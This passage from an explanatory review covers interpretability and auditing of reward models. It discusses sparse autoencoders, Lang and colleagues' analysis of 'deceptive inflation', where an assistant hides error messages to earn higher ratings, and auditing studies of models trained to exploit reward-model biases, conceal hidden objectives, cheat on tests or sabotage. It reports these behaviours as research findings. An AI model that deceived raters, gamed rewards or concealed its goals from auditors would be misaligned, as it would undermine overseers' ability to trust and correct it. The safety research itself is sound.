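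In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs find rare features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and gave each SAE the correct number of features to look for. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best, a TopK design like the one Li and colleagues used on reward models, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features behind them.

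### What the annotators could not see

More comparisons do not help when the deciding fact is hidden from everyone who labels the data. Lang and colleagues analysed this case mathematically. Their annotators see only part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect:

P(A chosen) = σ(expected value of A − expected value of B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected values in place of true ones. The annotators judge sensibly given what they see. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so it learns to reward whatever looks best to them.

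In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and the annotator reads only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose skipping a package is worth 0, failing to install it with a visible error is worth −4, and failing with the error hidden is worth −5. An annotator who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance of a skipped package. The expected value is −0.5, so the hidden failure scores 3.5 points more than the visible one, although it is worse. To rank them correctly, the annotator would have to think the chance of a hidden failure was above 80%.

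Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gets a higher score by making people overestimate its work. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If annotators assume that the assistant did nothing whenever the log shows nothing, it learns to produce long logs that people don't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that when the log depends only on what happened, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, RLHF produces at least one of these faults.

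Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what annotators believe, but even a perfect model of those beliefs may leave some values undetermined. In the same example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If an annotator considers the two cases equally likely and values such a log at 6, both cases could be worth 6, or the honest one could be worth 2 and the other 10. The annotator would make the same choices either way, but an assistant that learned the second set of values would hide errors. In the example with long logs, however, the choices and the known beliefs are enough to work out every value.

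Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where they knew the annotators' beliefs. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck. They also proved that when the choices do determine the values, small mistakes about annotators' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values. Real annotators are harder to model because their beliefs differ from person to person and developers do not know what those beliefs are.

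The surest remedy is to show annotators more, as OpenAI did by adding white lines to the robot's scene. Developers who cannot afford to give annotators a full view of every case could do so for some cases and combine those labels with cheaper ones. Data cleaning cannot help if all the labels come from people with the same limited view. Inspecting the model might help if it receives more information than the annotators, as Lang and colleagues assume the assistant does. A reward model that receives only the annotator's view does not contain the missing fact, so no tool could find it there.

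### Inspectors who share the bias

Even if a search finds the right feature and shows that a reward model favours confident, specific claims, someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. If such claims mislead most people about what makes a good answer, most inspectors will approve the feature, and a majority vote among them will help no more than it does among annotators.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and note that researchers discovered many common biases only recently. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically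 different ways.

Using language models as inspectors raises the same difficulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the CoLA dataset labelled as grammatical. To check the labels, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority judgment as correct. By that measure, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. The language models may have noticed errors that people missed, or they may have made errors of their own.

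Better tools can make a feature easier to see, but they don't show whether it is a fault. A different inspector might help, such as a specialist or someone from a group that does not share the belief. Tasks with answers that people can check, such as calculations or programs, would also help. For questions of taste or values, developers first have to decide what they want.

### Can auditors find a planted fault?

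When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what an auditor should find. In the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a language model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

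That result is encouraging, but the fault was unlike one that annotators might cause. The researchers had invented the biases and trained the model on documents describing them, so auditors with access to the training data could search for those descriptions. Marks, who also led the SHIFT work, later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs in the audit. When a model learns a bias from thousands of ordinary labels, there is no written description to find.

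In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Its training documents described 52 supposed biases, such as preferences for film recommendations and for unnecessary decimal places. The rebuilt model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of its later training. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

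The researchers found one SAE feature that was active both where the model exploited several of the biases and on the documents describing them. In the original Llama model, however, this feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. The researchers already knew which biases to look for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

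Later tests replaced teams of people with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But these three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, so this test was easier than the 2025 audit.

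*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 versions of Llama that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong. Half were trained on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, and all were then trained not to disclose it. An agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success.

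| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with varied prompts from another AI | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts from another AI | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with varied prompts from another AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
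| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one set of models, the agent found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features about regulation, and in 1 of 16 without them. Two of the best tools in the table found it in 15.

The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer even when its tools produced useful evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Summaries of another model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. With models that deferred to mistaken users, the summaries raised the agent's success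 from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But they also distracted it from behaviours it would otherwise have found.

A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes. The harder problem is that success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the fault. The most difficult models were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. Learning from examples is also closer to how a model would pick up annotators' biases, although such a model would not necessarily conceal them. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations.

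### Do simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders?

SAEs have also had weak results outside *AuditBench*. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built from SAE features with classifiers trained directly on a language model's activations. They used 113 datasets and made the task harder in several ways, such as providing few examples or randomly flipping some training labels. SAE features should have helped if they represented the relevant concepts and left out the noise. But adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's options produced no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

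Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new ways of disguising such requests. An ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect, while one that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, arguing that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

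SAEs did help that team notice spurious features in its data, including formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests. But this may not require an SAE either. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to discover that AI-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human-written ones more often ended with a space. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary classifier by looking at which words and punctuation marks activated it most.

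Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these experiments test the wrong thing. The researchers had already chosen the concept they wanted to detect, and a classifier trained to detect it has an advantage because an SAE loses some information when it rebuilds the activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when Movva and colleagues used one to find what annotators preferred. In that study, more of the properties found by the SAE were significantly linked to annotators' choices than of those proposed by a language model, which gives the argument some direct support.

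Marks argues instead that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, and that a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of looking inside models to finding unexpected problems, and thinks most of the value would come from corrections of the kind SHIFT was designed to make.

Both replies depend on the features being meaningful, which is hard to verify. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. The best of these versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, and a normal SAE scored 0.90. These versions were also about as good at changing particular facts in a model's output, scoring 0.73 to the normal SAEs' 0.72. A feature with a clear name and a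 measurable effect may therefore reflect only one of many ways to divide up the activations.

This matters less for finding biases in preference data, where a feature is useful if it predicts annotators' choices, even if a language model doesn't use it internally. The larger worry there is that the features are incomplete. On HH-RLHF, they captured only 30% of what a reward model learned.
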